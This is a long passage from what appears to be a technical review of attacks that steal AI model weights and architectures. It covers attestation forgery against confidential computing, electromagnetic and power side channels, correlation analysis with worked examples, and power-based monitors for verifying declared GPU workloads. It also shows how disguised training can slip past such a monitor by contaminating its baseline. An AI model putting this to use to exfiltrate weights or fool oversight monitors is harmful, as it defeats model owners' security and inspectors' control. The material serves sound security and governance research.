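Encrypting the link was the obvious defense against Hermes, and NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can do this as part of confidential computing. Confidential computing began with CPU enclaves such as Intel's SGX. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) explains that these enclaves also shut out the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines. A CPU enclave couldn't protect weights once they were sent to an ordinary GPU.

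According to Jain and colleagues, the newer GPUs extend the protected area. The CPU and GPU encrypt the data and kernel information they exchange, and GPUs in the same protected group also encrypt their NVLink traffic, so an analyser on the link would record only unreadable data. Before sending the weights, the model's owner can request an attestation from the machine, which is a signed statement that the hardware is genuine and the protection is on.

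Encryption hides the content of a message but not necessarily its length or timing, so an observer may still see how much data crosses the link and when. The weights remain unencrypted in the GPU's memory because the GPU reads them constantly, and decrypting them each time would be too slow. The hardware controls which programs can read them, but an attacker who reached the memory with a physical probe or through a firmware flaw could still recover them.

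Jain and colleagues estimate that this protection adds roughly 10–20% to latency and say that most inference therefore runs without it. Every machine that handles the model must also support the protection, since a single unprotected machine would expose the weights.

Two physical attacks published in October 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, used a probe board placed between a server's CPU and its memory modules. WireTap attacked Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to the DDR5 memory in newer Intel and AMD servers. These processors encrypt their memory, but the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers could work out a secret key by comparing encrypted values while the processor was using it.

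The keys they recovered included those that Intel machines use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear protected, and TEE.fail showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing. The attacker doesn't have to break the encryption on the PCIe link or read the GPU's memory, because a model owner who trusts a forged attestation would send the weights to a machine that the attacker can read. Both attacks require physical access to the server, but a cloud provider's staff may have that, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the provider.

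### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

*CloakLM* (Jain et al., June 2026) is designed to make a stolen copy of GPU memory harder to use. Serving software such as PyTorch and vLLM usually stores weights in large continuous blocks, in a predictable order, so someone with a raw copy can work out where each layer begins and its shape. CloakLM shuffles the order of the layers and the weights within them, and scatters the memory pages that hold them. The legitimate program can still read the weights at the addresses it normally uses.

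CloakLM also limits how quickly an attacker can extract data over PCIe, to counter attacks such as TunnelS, in which a computer outside the service uses idle time on the link to copy GPU memory. CloakLM needs no special hardware and can run alongside confidential computing. Jain and colleagues report that LLaMA and Qwen language models ran almost as fast with CloakLM as without it.

These defenses are meant to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. An attacker who controls the operating system or can read the table that maps the pages can undo the scrambling. The weights also remain readable, though out of order. If the stolen model is a modified version of a public one, many fragments will closely resemble the public weights, and an attacker might be able to put them back in order by comparing the two.

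## Reading the architecture from power and electromagnetic emissions

An attacker can measure the power a chip uses to run a model, or the electromagnetic emissions that vary with that power, without tapping the machine's buses. Encrypting the model or scrambling its weights in memory doesn't hide these signals. Published attacks on GPUs have used sensors ranging from a probe on the chip to an antenna in the next room.

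### Why layers show up in a trace

On a GPU, a convolution and an activation function such as ReLU draw different amounts of current and access memory in different rhythms. The convolution does many multiplications with each value it reads, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, while the activation function does very little with each value and spends most of its time moving data. Between operations, the GPU waits for all its threads to finish, and the current briefly drops. In a clear trace, a network therefore looks like a row of blocks separated by gaps, and a larger layer usually makes a longer block.

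An attacker can pick up this pattern in two ways. The current in a power cable creates a magnetic field, so a magnetic sensor can follow the GPU's power use, but the field is too weak to measure more than a short distance away. The GPU's clocks also emit radio waves, which travel much farther. Memory accesses make these waves stronger or weaker, much as a voice changes the strength of an AM radio signal. If c(t) is the wave from the clock and a(t) is the memory activity, an antenna receives roughly

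s(t) = c(t) · a(t)

and the attacker recovers a(t) by tracking how strong the signal is.

The simplest method is to read a trace directly, by counting the blocks and measuring their lengths. In profiling, the attacker instead runs networks with known layers on their own device, trains a classifier on the traces, and applies it to the victim's trace. The classifier can detect differences that a person would miss, but it can recognize only the kinds of layers in its training data, and it works best if the victim's device behaves like the attacker's. Horváth and colleagues note in their survey that traces from more advanced chips are often too unclear to read directly, partly because these chips do so much work in parallel.

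Different layers can also require the same amount of computation. On an image of 28×28 positions, a 3×4 filter and a 4×3 filter each fit in 650 places and need 7,800 multiplications. Horváth and colleagues ran both on an FPGA and could still distinguish the averaged traces. An attacker with reference traces for both shapes could therefore tell which one the victim used. However, every attack on architecture in their survey assumes square filters, so none would include either shape among its candidates.

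### A probe on a small GPU

In *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021) read traces directly, as CSI NN had done earlier on a microcontroller. They attacked a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer with a 128-core GPU. They removed its heatsink and placed an electromagnetic probe above the chip, where the signal looked clearest. The GPU ran a small image classifier with two convolutional layers followed by several fully connected ones.

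Each layer was visible in the trace, and when the researchers increased the number of fully connected layers from four to six, the extra layers appeared as extra peaks. Layers with more neurons took longer because 128 cores can't do all of a layer's multiplications at once. A layer with 400 inputs and 120 neurons, for example, needs 48,000. Between 30 and 100 neurons, the time increased roughly linearly, but even after averaging 50 measurements for each size, the researchers couldn't reliably detect a difference of one neuron.

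Chmielewski and Weissbart also timed activation functions on 4,704 values. ReLU took 33.5 microseconds on average, tanh 36.0, sigmoid 43.3 and softmax 124.5. They call it trivial to recover the function from these times, but the slowest ReLU and the fastest tanh both took 34 microseconds, so an attacker with only one measurement could confuse the two. The times also depend on how many values the function processes, which the attacker has to find out first.

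The attack recovered a sequence of layers, their approximate widths and their activation functions, but not the filter sizes. The researchers tested only variations of one small network. They also made the victim's program send a signal at the start and end of each inference, whereas a real attacker would have to find these points in the trace.

### A sensor on the power cable

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, used profiling against much larger networks on desktop GPUs. Their $3 magnetic sensor took 47,000 readings a second and had to be within millimetres of the GPU's power cable, which usually means inside the computer's case. The signal depended on the kind of operation and not on the numbers being processed, so it couldn't reveal weights. Attacks on weights, such as BarraCUDA and Kraken, have to detect much fainter differences in the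 signal.

The attacker submits one batch of inputs and records one trace. A bidirectional LSTM then labels each reading with the operation running at that moment, much as DeepTheft later did with readings from a CPU's energy counter. Maia and colleagues trained the LSTM on 500 networks and tested it on 64 others with up to 514 operations each.

On a Titan V GPU, the LSTM labelled 96.8% of readings correctly. This figure is weighted towards convolutions, which run the longest and produced about three quarters of the readings. The LSTM recognised 99.6% of convolution readings but only 51% of sigmoid readings and 56% of tanh readings. The attack recovered the whole sequence correctly for 40 of the 64 networks, which is a more informative measure. The average error rate, measured in corrections per operation as for DeepSniffer, was 11.8%. Since 40 networks had no errors, the other 24 must have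 averaged about 31%.

Further classifiers estimate each layer's settings from the shape and length of its block. They also use the block that follows, because an activation or pooling step processes every output of the layer before it. On 1,804 convolutional layers, the estimates were 96–97% accurate on average.

Separate estimates can contradict each other, so the last step looks for whole numbers that fit together and are as close as possible to the estimates. It minimises

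Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

where xᵢ* is an estimate and xᵢ is the final value. Suppose a layer has an input 56 positions wide and a stride of 1, and the classifiers estimate a filter width of 3.4, padding of 1.2 and an output width of 55. A filter width of 3, padding of 1 and an output width of 56 satisfy the formula for convolutions, and the sum is 0.16 + 0.04 + 1 = 1.20. The next best choice, the same filter with no padding and an output width of 54, gives 2.60. The attack assumes that filter widths are odd, which rules out some unusual designs.

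Maia and colleagues also tested whether a reconstructed architecture helps an attacker fool an uncommon network, a question Hu and colleagues had left open. They downloaded four little-used digit classifiers that weren't in the training set. Against one of them, adversarial examples made with the reconstructed architecture succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the true architecture and 22–24% for the architectures of the other three. Against another, the reconstructed architecture had only a small advantage, with a success rate of 80.2% compared with 76.8% for one of the wrong architectures.

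The attacker needs a GPU similar to the victim's. Training on one GTX 1080 and attacking another worked nearly as well as using the same card for both. When the training data came only from other GPU models, labelling accuracy ranged from 93.9% on a GTX 1080 down to 61.3% on the older GTX 960.

### Moving the receiver away

*CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan et al., 2022) used the strong signal that the memory clock of an RTX 2080 GPU emits at about 1,700 MHz. Manufacturers vary the clock's frequency slightly to reduce interference with other devices. This spreads the signal over a wider band and makes it harder to separate from noise at a distance. But the variation follows a repeating pattern, so an attacker can measure it on their own GPU and remove it from the victim's signal. Liang and colleagues did this with a trace recorded two metres away, behind an office wall, and most of the layers'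 important features became visible again.

They recognised layer types by shape. A convolution, for example, starts with strong oscillations, rises and falls in an arc, and ends with a gap. They then estimated the filter size, the number of filters and the stride from the length of the block. To limit the number of combinations to 30, they relied on the values most common in published networks: three filter sizes, two strides and five filter counts.

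The length of a block may still fit several combinations of settings such as stride and number of filters. A filter with a stride of 2 is applied at a quarter as many positions as one with a stride of 1, so 256 filters with a stride of 2 need as many multiplications as 64 filters with a stride of 1. The attack therefore aims to recover full layer sizes only for conventional designs. Its case studies, including VGG and ResNet, all used such designs.

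Later attacks used trained classifiers instead of patterns visible to a person. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, again used the Jetson Nano, running 15 popular image networks, including EfficientNets, MobileNets and NASNet. They found that deep learning could easily distinguish the networks by the GPU's electromagnetic emissions. The task was to identify which of the 15 networks was running, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

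### What ModelSpy's percentages measure

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct model architectures from across a room. Their attack, ModelSpy, uses an antenna and a radio receiver that fit in a 20-litre backpack. They tested it on five consumer GPUs from NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series, normally from one metre away.

Profiling needs many labelled traces, and radio recordings are slow to collect and label. The researchers therefore first trained their neural network on records of memory activity from 2,300 architectures. A profiling tool can collect these records automatically on the attacker's own GPU, and memory activity rises and falls at about the same times as the radio signal. The researchers then used radio recordings of 260 more architectures to adapt the network to the noisier signal, and tested it on another 260.

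Popular Science reported that ModelSpy could reconstruct a model's layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy. This is the share of moments in the signal that the attack matched to the right type of layer, so layers that run longer count for more. The paper's other main figure, 94.0%, is the share of layer settings, such as filter sizes, that the attack estimated correctly. Neither figure measures how often the attack recovered a whole network without mistakes.

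Xiao and colleagues also retrained Maia's method on their own radio signals, which lets readers separate the effect of the method from the effect of distance.

| Attack | Signal | Moments labelled correctly | Corrections per operation | Settings correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Power cable, Titan V | 96.8% | 0.118 | 96–97% |
| Same method, retrained | Radio, five GPUs | 87.1% | 0.49 | about 80% |
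| ModelSpy | Radio, five GPUs | 97.6% | 0.14 | 94.0% |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, because the first comes from a different set of networks. ModelSpy was far more accurate than the older method on the weaker signal, but its output still needed about one correction for every seven operations. That rate was lower for variants of AlexNet (0.046) and higher for variants of ResNet-101 (0.20). ModelSpy aims to recover a network's full layer sizes, but for a deep network it produces a good approximation with many small errors.

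The distance tests used one GPU, an RTX 3060 Ti, and 100 architectures. At five metres, ModelSpy labelled 86.7% of moments and 81.7% of settings correctly. At seven metres, it labelled 42.3% of moments correctly, and Xiao and colleagues give the working range as six metres. In a preliminary test with a parabolic antenna, the attack worked from more than ten metres away.

Walls reduced accuracy less. Without a wall, the attack labelled layers with 97.1% accuracy. Through glass, wood and concrete, accuracy was above 90.1% according to the paper's text, but about 96% for all three in its chart. Estimates of settings were least accurate through concrete, at 85.7%, compared with 88.4% without a wall. The results without a wall match those from the usual distance of one metre, so the test probably doesn't show how well the attack works through a wall from five metres away.

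The attacker also benefits from knowing the victim's software and GPU. When trained only on PyTorch, ModelSpy labelled 66.9% of moments correctly for victims running TensorFlow. Training on both libraries raised this to 95.0%. When the training and victim GPUs came from different generations, average accuracy was 70.5%.

### Noise, batches and large language models

All these experiments measured one victim at a time, while a server room contains many machines. Maia and colleagues found that several GPUs in one computer didn't interfere with their sensor if the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart. A distant antenna can't separate sources so easily. A busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the victim reduced ModelSpy's layer-labelling score from 97.1% to 88.4%, though at two metres it had almost no effect. Identical GPUs running other neural networks would be much harder to filter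 out than Wi-Fi, which is quite unlike a GPU's signal, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test that.

Unrelated work on the victim's own GPU is a more serious problem for the attacker. Maia and colleagues gradually added such work while recording the victim's signal. Light loads made little difference, but accuracy fell below 50% once the added work took up about 45–50% of the GPU's capacity. A constant heavy load distorted the signal completely. An owner could use this as a defence, but it would use more power and leave less capacity for useful work. Maia and colleagues also tried adding operations whose results the network never used. The classifier still recognised each operation, but the reconstructed architecture was wrong because the attacker couldn't tell which operations mattered. This defence slows inference in proportion to the work added.

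Batch size matters because a single image may not keep the GPU busy long enough to produce clear blocks. In the attack by Maia et al., the attacker can choose a large enough batch, typically 64 to 96 images for networks that process full-size photographs. Maia et al. suggest processing one image at a time as a defence. ModelSpy's attacker only listens, so the victim determines the batch size. The ModelSpy researchers give self-driving cars as an example of a target, but they tested batches of 64 to 784 images, so their results provide little evidence about a device that handles each camera image as it arrives.

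The evidence on large language models is limited. ModelSpy reconstructed variants of BERT, an early language model built from transformer layers, with an error rate of 0.093. Xiao and colleagues also recorded signals from models they label ChatGPT and Llama and argue that the attack could extend to them, but they give no accuracy figures. Such models repeat nearly identical blocks, which may make the task easier because the attacker needs to work out only one block and count the rest. But the tested GPUs had at most 16 gigabytes of memory, while a leading language model runs on many larger GPUs at once, each emitting a signal for its own part of the model. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate these signals, but leave this to future work.

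### Checking what a GPU is running

Power and electromagnetic signals could also help to enforce rules on AI. Under some proposed international agreements, the operator of a data centre would declare what its GPUs are doing, and an inspector would check that they weren't secretly training a model. The inspector would only need to know whether the GPUs were doing the declared work, not what the model's layers were.

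One approach is to train a classifier on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used power recordings of 17 open models and 25 non-AI programs on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on families of models it hadn't seen. Detection fell to 48–88% when a light form of training was disguised by mixing it with other work, but a second test, which looks for the moments when weights change, raised it to at least 98%.

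Kimpson's own method needs no examples of prohibited work. He clamped a current sensor to the supply cable of an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of data. He then fitted an anomaly detector only to five-second windows of permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating text). The detector flags any window that differs too much from these.

The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work or running the two side by side. When Kimpson used the method as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among text generation, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but only about 28 minutes of that was text generation, and the rest was idling. The true false-alarm rate during text generation could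 therefore be as high as about six an hour.

The method depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate set of these recordings would exceed it. If an operator secretly trains a model during slightly more than 5% of that set, the threshold rises to the level of training. Adding 18 windows of training to the original 340 reduced detection of the hardest-to-detect disguise to zero, and permitted work set off no alarms. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work.

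An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, because undeclared work unrelated to AI also triggers the monitor. Kimpson did not test operators who adapt their disguises to the monitor, or the diluted training that had caused trouble for the earlier classifier. All his AI workloads used one small model, with 168 million weights, on a single GPU. An operator serving many models would have to declare and record far more kinds of work, and frontier training uses many GPUs at once.

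## Recovering the weights from power and electromagnetic emissions

Nearly every physical attack on a network's weights uses correlation analysis, a method cryptographers developed to recover cipher keys. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the signal would vary across inputs if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with thousands or millions of traces.

### Testing a guess

A chip computes a weighted sum by adding one product after another to a running total, which it keeps in a register, a small storage cell inside the processor. The total starts at z(0) = 0, and each step adds one product of a weight and an input:

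z(i+1) = w(i)·x(i) + z(i)

Storing a number takes an amount of energy that depends on its bits. The attacker needs a leakage model to turn a predicted running sum into a predicted signal. The Hamming-weight model counts the 1s in the stored number, and the Hamming-distance model counts the bits that flip when a new number overwrites the old one:

Hamming weight: L = HW(z(i))

Hamming distance: L = HW(z(i−1) ⊕ z(i))

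The Hamming weight of a binary number, HW(x), is how many 1s it contains. The Hamming distance between two numbers, HW(x ⊕ y), is how many bit positions differ between them. If a register changes from 0111 to 1000, the new value has a Hamming weight of 1, and the Hamming distance between the two values is 4. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) used the Hamming-weight model for microcontrollers, whose data wires return to all zeros before every instruction. The Hamming-distance model suits registers that the chip overwrites repeatedly.

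Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the attacker knows the inputs in four traces were 1, 2, 3 and 7. The chip stores the products 5, 10, 15 and 35, which contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones in binary. Without noise, the signal is proportional to those counts. The attacker makes the same calculation for every possible weight.

| Guess | Products | Predicted leakage | Correlation with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
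| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 21 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 35 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 9, 18, 27, 63 | 2, 2, 4, 6 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 10, 20, 30, 70 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |

The last column is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If h is the predicted leakage in each trace, t is the measured signal, and a bar marks an average,

ρ = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)² )

A correlation of 1 means that the prediction and the signal rise and fall together perfectly. Real traces also contain noise and activity from the rest of the chip, which lower the correlation. In one of Batina and colleagues' experiments, the correct weight had a correlation of only about 0.1, and it took about 50,000 traces to distinguish it from the wrong ones.

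The guess of 10 does as well as the true weight because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits. Qaiss and colleagues found a similar problem with the first weight of a sum in floating-point arithmetic, where doubling changes only the exponent. Later weights are easier to tell from their doubles because the chip adds their products to a total that is no longer zero, so doubling the weight usually changes other bits of the result too.

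Each prediction depends on the running sum and on the outputs of earlier layers, so the attacker has to recover the weights in the order the chip uses them. Recovering them one at a time keeps the number of guesses small. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has 35,330 possible values, so a filter with nine weights takes about 318,000 guesses, compared with about 10⁴¹ if the attacker guessed all nine at once. The attacker can reuse one set of traces for every weight, but a wrong weight can spoil the predictions for the weights that follow.

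### Whole networks on microcontrollers

Microcontrollers are the easiest targets because they do one multiplication at a time. Batina and colleagues attacked neural networks running on an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, chips similar to those in fitness trackers and smart-home devices. They opened the chip's package, placed an electromagnetic probe near it and gave the network random inputs. They could count the neurons by eye because each one appeared in the electromagnetic trace as a series of multiplications followed by an activation function.

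The boundaries between layers were harder to see, so the researchers used correlation to find them too. A neuron in the first layer multiplies its weights by the network's inputs, while a neuron in the second layer multiplies them by the first layer's outputs. The attacker tests both possibilities and keeps the one with the higher correlation. This attack recovers the architecture and the weights together.

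For each 32-bit weight, Batina and colleagues needed to recover only the sign, the exponent and the first seven binary digits after the point. They recovered a weight of 0.89, for example, as 0.890625. Each experiment on the 8-bit chip used about 1,000 traces, and the ARM chip needed about twice as many. Their copies of three networks that ran on the ARM chip were nearly as accurate as the originals.

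| Network | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Digit classifier with four hidden layers of 200 neurons | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Photo classifier with three convolutional layers | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The digit classifier had about 280,000 weights, and the average error in a recovered weight was about 0.0025. The photo classifier used 8-bit integers, and the attack on it took 10,000 to 50,000 traces, depending on which stored value the researchers targeted.

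These results suggest that the attack recovered complete networks, but Qaiss and colleagues list CSI NN among attacks that recovered only a few weights from early layers of small models. Horváth and colleagues write in their survey that most attacks on weights demonstrate the method on a single 3×3 filter, and that the success of entire extractions is largely a hypothesis based on good results in the first layer. CSI NN reports the accuracy of whole copies but not how many weights were right in each layer, so readers can't tell whether errors increased with depth.

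Batina and colleagues also argued that weights can be easier to steal than cipher keys, because the attacker doesn't need them exactly.

### BarraCUDA on Jetson GPUs

GPUs are harder targets because they run many threads at once, with timing that varies from run to run. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. They knew of no earlier physical attack that had done this on a GPU. The first preprint covered only the Jetson Nano, and a later revision added the Orin Nano. The conference version appeared in August 2025.

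The attacker needs an identical device to practise on. NVIDIA doesn't publish the code its TensorRT software uses for each layer, so the researchers examined the compiled program to find the order in which it adds the products. On the Jetson Nano, which used 16-bit floating-point weights, one instruction does two multiplications at once and keeps two running sums, which the program combines at the end. Because the sums are separate until then, the attacker can still guess one weight at a time.

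On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which used 8-bit integers, one instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds the products to the running sum. Guessing all four weights together would require testing 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. To avoid this, the attacker can set three of the four inputs to zero. This is easy in the first layer, but the attacker controls the inputs to deeper layers only indirectly, because they come from earlier layers.

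To find when a weight leaks, the researchers recorded one set of traces with that weight fixed and another with it changing at random, then looked for points where the two sets differed. They used the same test to place the probe. Good positions included a spot between two capacitors beside the chip, though they had removed the heatsink to reach the board.

The target was a version of EfficientNet, a compact image classifier, with random weights. On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from the first two convolutional layers, using up to 20 million traces. Recording the traces took 10 days, and aligning them took another day or two. On the Orin Nano, they recovered weights from the first layer only, using about 300,000 traces for an average weight and at most 3 million.

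The number of recovered weights is uncertain. A 2024 revision of the preprint lists 9,564 parameters for the Jetson Nano and 316 for the Orin Nano. Qaiss and colleagues, who consulted the BarraCUDA researchers, count 864 weights in EfficientNet's first layer and 288 in its second, or 1,152 in total. EfficientNet has millions of weights, so even 9,564 is well under 1% of them. At six minutes per weight, one machine would need more than 11 years to analyze a million weights, though an attacker could divide the work among many machines.

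Horvath and colleagues expected that deeper layers wouldn't need more traces, because the attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. They considered extracting a full model beyond their own resources but possible for a company or state with enough computing power. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access to their devices.

### Kraken and the Tensor Cores

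BarraCUDA targeted the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. Large networks mostly use Tensor Cores, specialised units that multiply small matrices in one instruction. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to these units by improving the leakage model.

A GPU runs threads in groups of 32 called warps. On the Jetson Orin Nano, one Tensor Core instruction uses the same weight with 16 different inputs and updates 16 running sums at about the same time. BarraCUDA's model predicted the bit flips for only one thread and treated the others as noise. Kraken adds up the flips in all 16 sums:

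P = HD(1) + HD(2) + … + HD(16)

where each HD is the Hamming distance between the old and new value of one sum. A larger part of the measured signal then depends on the guessed weight. The chip also uses the same weight again at later moments, as the filter moves across the image, so the attacker can combine several readings from one trace. With three such readings, the correct value of one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

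The victim was a network with two convolutional layers and 8-bit weights. Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights of the first layer, again choosing inputs so that only one weight mattered at a time. They did not attack the second layer.

Kraken gives the average number of traces per weight as 100,000 in one place and 300,000 in another. It compares this with the millions that BarraCUDA needed, but BarraCUDA's average was also 300,000 on the same board with 8-bit weights. Kraken's main advance is that it works on Tensor Cores and at a higher clock speed, and it is less clear how many traces it saves.

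### A signal from a metre away

Horvath and colleagues also tested whether weights leak at a distance. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 and placed an antenna 100 centimetres from the chip, behind glass. They tuned the receiver to the GPU's core clock because they expected its signal to carry more information about the data than the stronger memory clock signal that CLAIRVOYANCE used.

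The chip adds eight products before it stores a result. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights, which left 5,106 candidates for the last one. They recorded 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and attacked one weight in each of the first layer's three attention matrices. The correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. A random ranking would put it near the middle on average, so the signal contains information about the weights.

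Horvath and colleagues don't consider this a practical attack. Without the seven known weights, the attacker would have to hold most of the sum constant while varying one input. That is difficult with a language model because the model converts each word or part of a word into a fixed list of numbers that a user can't set individually.

They do argue that an attacker may need far fewer weights than a language model contains. Many developers adapt an open model with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction:

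W′ = W + B·A

A 2048×2048 matrix W has about 4.2 million weights. The correction has only 32,768 weights, split between B (2048×8) and A (8×2048). An attacker who identifies the public model can download W and needs to steal only B and A.

This would make the task much smaller, but 32,768 weights is still more than a hundred times the number that Kraken recovered. A developer also usually adapts many matrices in many layers. Some developers add the correction to W before deploying the model. The chip then never uses B and A separately, so the attacker has to infer them from the combined weights. Horvath and colleagues did not test the argument by stealing a fine-tuned model.

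### Why a network resists a method that breaks ciphers

BarraCUDA and Kraken attacked early layers, and in principle an attacker could continue through the rest of the network in the same way. Qaiss and colleagues tested this in a simulation that favored the attacker, who knew the architecture and saw the Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every running sum without noise. The networks were trained image classifiers that used 16-bit floating-point numbers.

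| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | – | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000, to match its accuracy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000, to match its accuracy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth matters more than size. Exact recovery is even harder, and some weights of the eight-layer network were wrong even with 150,000 traces. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth more than $5,000.

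Ciphers are easy targets for correlation analysis because they are designed to make every small change spread. In AES, changing one bit of the key changes the next result irregularly, so a wrong guess predicts quite different leakage. In a neural network, however, a slightly wrong weight gives only a slightly wrong product. Without noise, the attack can fail only if a wrong weight predicts exactly the same leakage as the right one in every trace, which happens often in neural networks, partly because of rounding.

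A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between representable numbers grow as the numbers get larger. In a format with four significant binary digits, the next number after 1 is 1.125, but between 8 and 16 the format can represent only whole numbers. Suppose the running sum is 8 and the attacker wants to know whether the next weight is 1 or 1.125.

| Input | Sum if the weight is 1 | Sum if the weight is 1.125 | What the chip stores |
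|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.125 | 9 in both cases |
| 2 | 10 | 10.25 | 10 in both cases |
| 6 | 14 | 14.75 | 14 or 15 |

With an input of 1 or 2, the register holds the same bits for both weights, so the attacker cannot distinguish them with any leakage model and needs a trace with a different input, such as 6. If the running sum had been zero, an input of 1 would have been enough, because the chip can store both 1 and 1.125.

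16-bit floating-point numbers have 11 significant binary digits, so adding a product to a sum thousands of times larger leaves the sum unchanged. A filter in VGG-11 can have 4,608 weights, and the running sum tends to grow as the chip adds the product of each weight and its input. In the eight-layer network, two neighbouring values of the first weight in a sum gave the same result for about 25% of inputs. This rose to about 50% for the second weight and approached 100% for weights late in a long sum.

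### Deep layers see less variety

Varying the inputs helps the attacker tell such weights apart, but deep layers receive fewer distinct values. An image classifier gradually discards the differences between photographs of dogs until little more than the class remains, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. In the example above, if the input is always 0, 1 or 2 and the running sum is always 8, the attacker cannot distinguish a weight of 1 from one of 1.125, however many traces they collect.

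In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for a good approximation of the second layer, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. This contradicts the expectation stated in BarraCUDA that deeper layers wouldn't need more traces.

Part of the problem did not show up in BarraCUDA because of its choice of victim and inputs. Qaiss and colleagues gave the eight-layer network random weights between −5 and 5, as BarraCUDA had done with its victim, and the intermediate values overflowed the 16-bit format from the fourth convolutional layer onwards. With PyTorch's small random initial weights, the values shrank towards zero instead. In both cases the attack eventually recovered no weights correctly. It got much further into the trained network, especially with real photographs, which produced more varied values in deep layers than random pixels did.

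Some of a filter's positions in the image receive a wider range of inputs than others, so an attacker can also choose which position to use. The attack on VGG-11 succeeded when it used the best position for each weight, but failed even with 40,000 traces when it used one fixed position, as in earlier work.

The signs of a filter's weights are also hard to recover when its inputs have passed through ReLU, because those inputs are never negative. Reversing the signs of all the weights in the filter reverses the sign of every running sum and changes its Hamming weight by exactly one. A constant difference doesn't affect correlation, so the two versions give almost the same results. Qaiss and colleagues resolved this by testing which sign gave better correlations in the next layer. In the last layer, they used a few labelled images, because a reversed filter makes the network consistently get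 one class wrong.

### Why an approximate copy is easier

The eight-layer copy made from 5,000 traces had many wrong weights but was as accurate as the original, at about 84%. The attacker used the Hamming-distance leakage model; with the Hamming-weight model, the same result took 20,000 traces.

The copy works because the rounding that keeps the attacker from finding a weight's exact value also removes the effect of the resulting error. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, over 80% of the running sums were identical to the original ones within a few more additions. ReLU removes other errors because it turns all negative values, such as −3 and −3.1, into zero. The attack couldn't recover some weights in VGG-11 because their inputs were always zero, but for the same reason those weights didn't affect the output.

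Adversarial examples made with the 5,000-trace copy fooled the victim about as often as examples made with the victim's own weights. This suggests that the two networks behave very similarly, which equal accuracy alone wouldn't guarantee.

In their survey, Horváth and colleagues had been more pessimistic about errors. They added random noise to the weights of trained networks and found that MobileNet's accuracy stayed above 77.8% only if the correlation between the true and altered weights was higher than 0.9994. But random noise does not represent the errors of an attack with noise-free measurements well, because many of those errors are in weights that hardly affect the result. Qaiss and colleagues ran the attack itself, so their result is better evidence for noise-free measurements. With noisy measurements, the errors may be larger and the survey's finding more relevant.

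An attacker who can recover only the first layers can still use them. Extraction starts to fail where the best guess no longer stands out from the others, so the attacker can tell which layers to trust. The attacker then keeps those layers, gives the remaining ones new random weights and trains the network on their own data. Qaiss and colleagues found that each additional block of recovered layers substantially reduced the number of labelled images needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the victim's accuracy, and made adversarial examples more effective against the victim. The attacker still needs suitable training data, and these tests used layers recovered without noise.

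### Adding realistic noise

Even the approximate copy requires many more traces when the leakage is noisy. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to the simulated leakage of the eight-layer network, a Hamming weight that can't exceed 16 because the register has 16 bits. When the noise had a standard deviation of 4 bits, a working copy took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. A standard deviation of 8 bits required about 400,000, and at 16 bits even 800,000 weren't enough.

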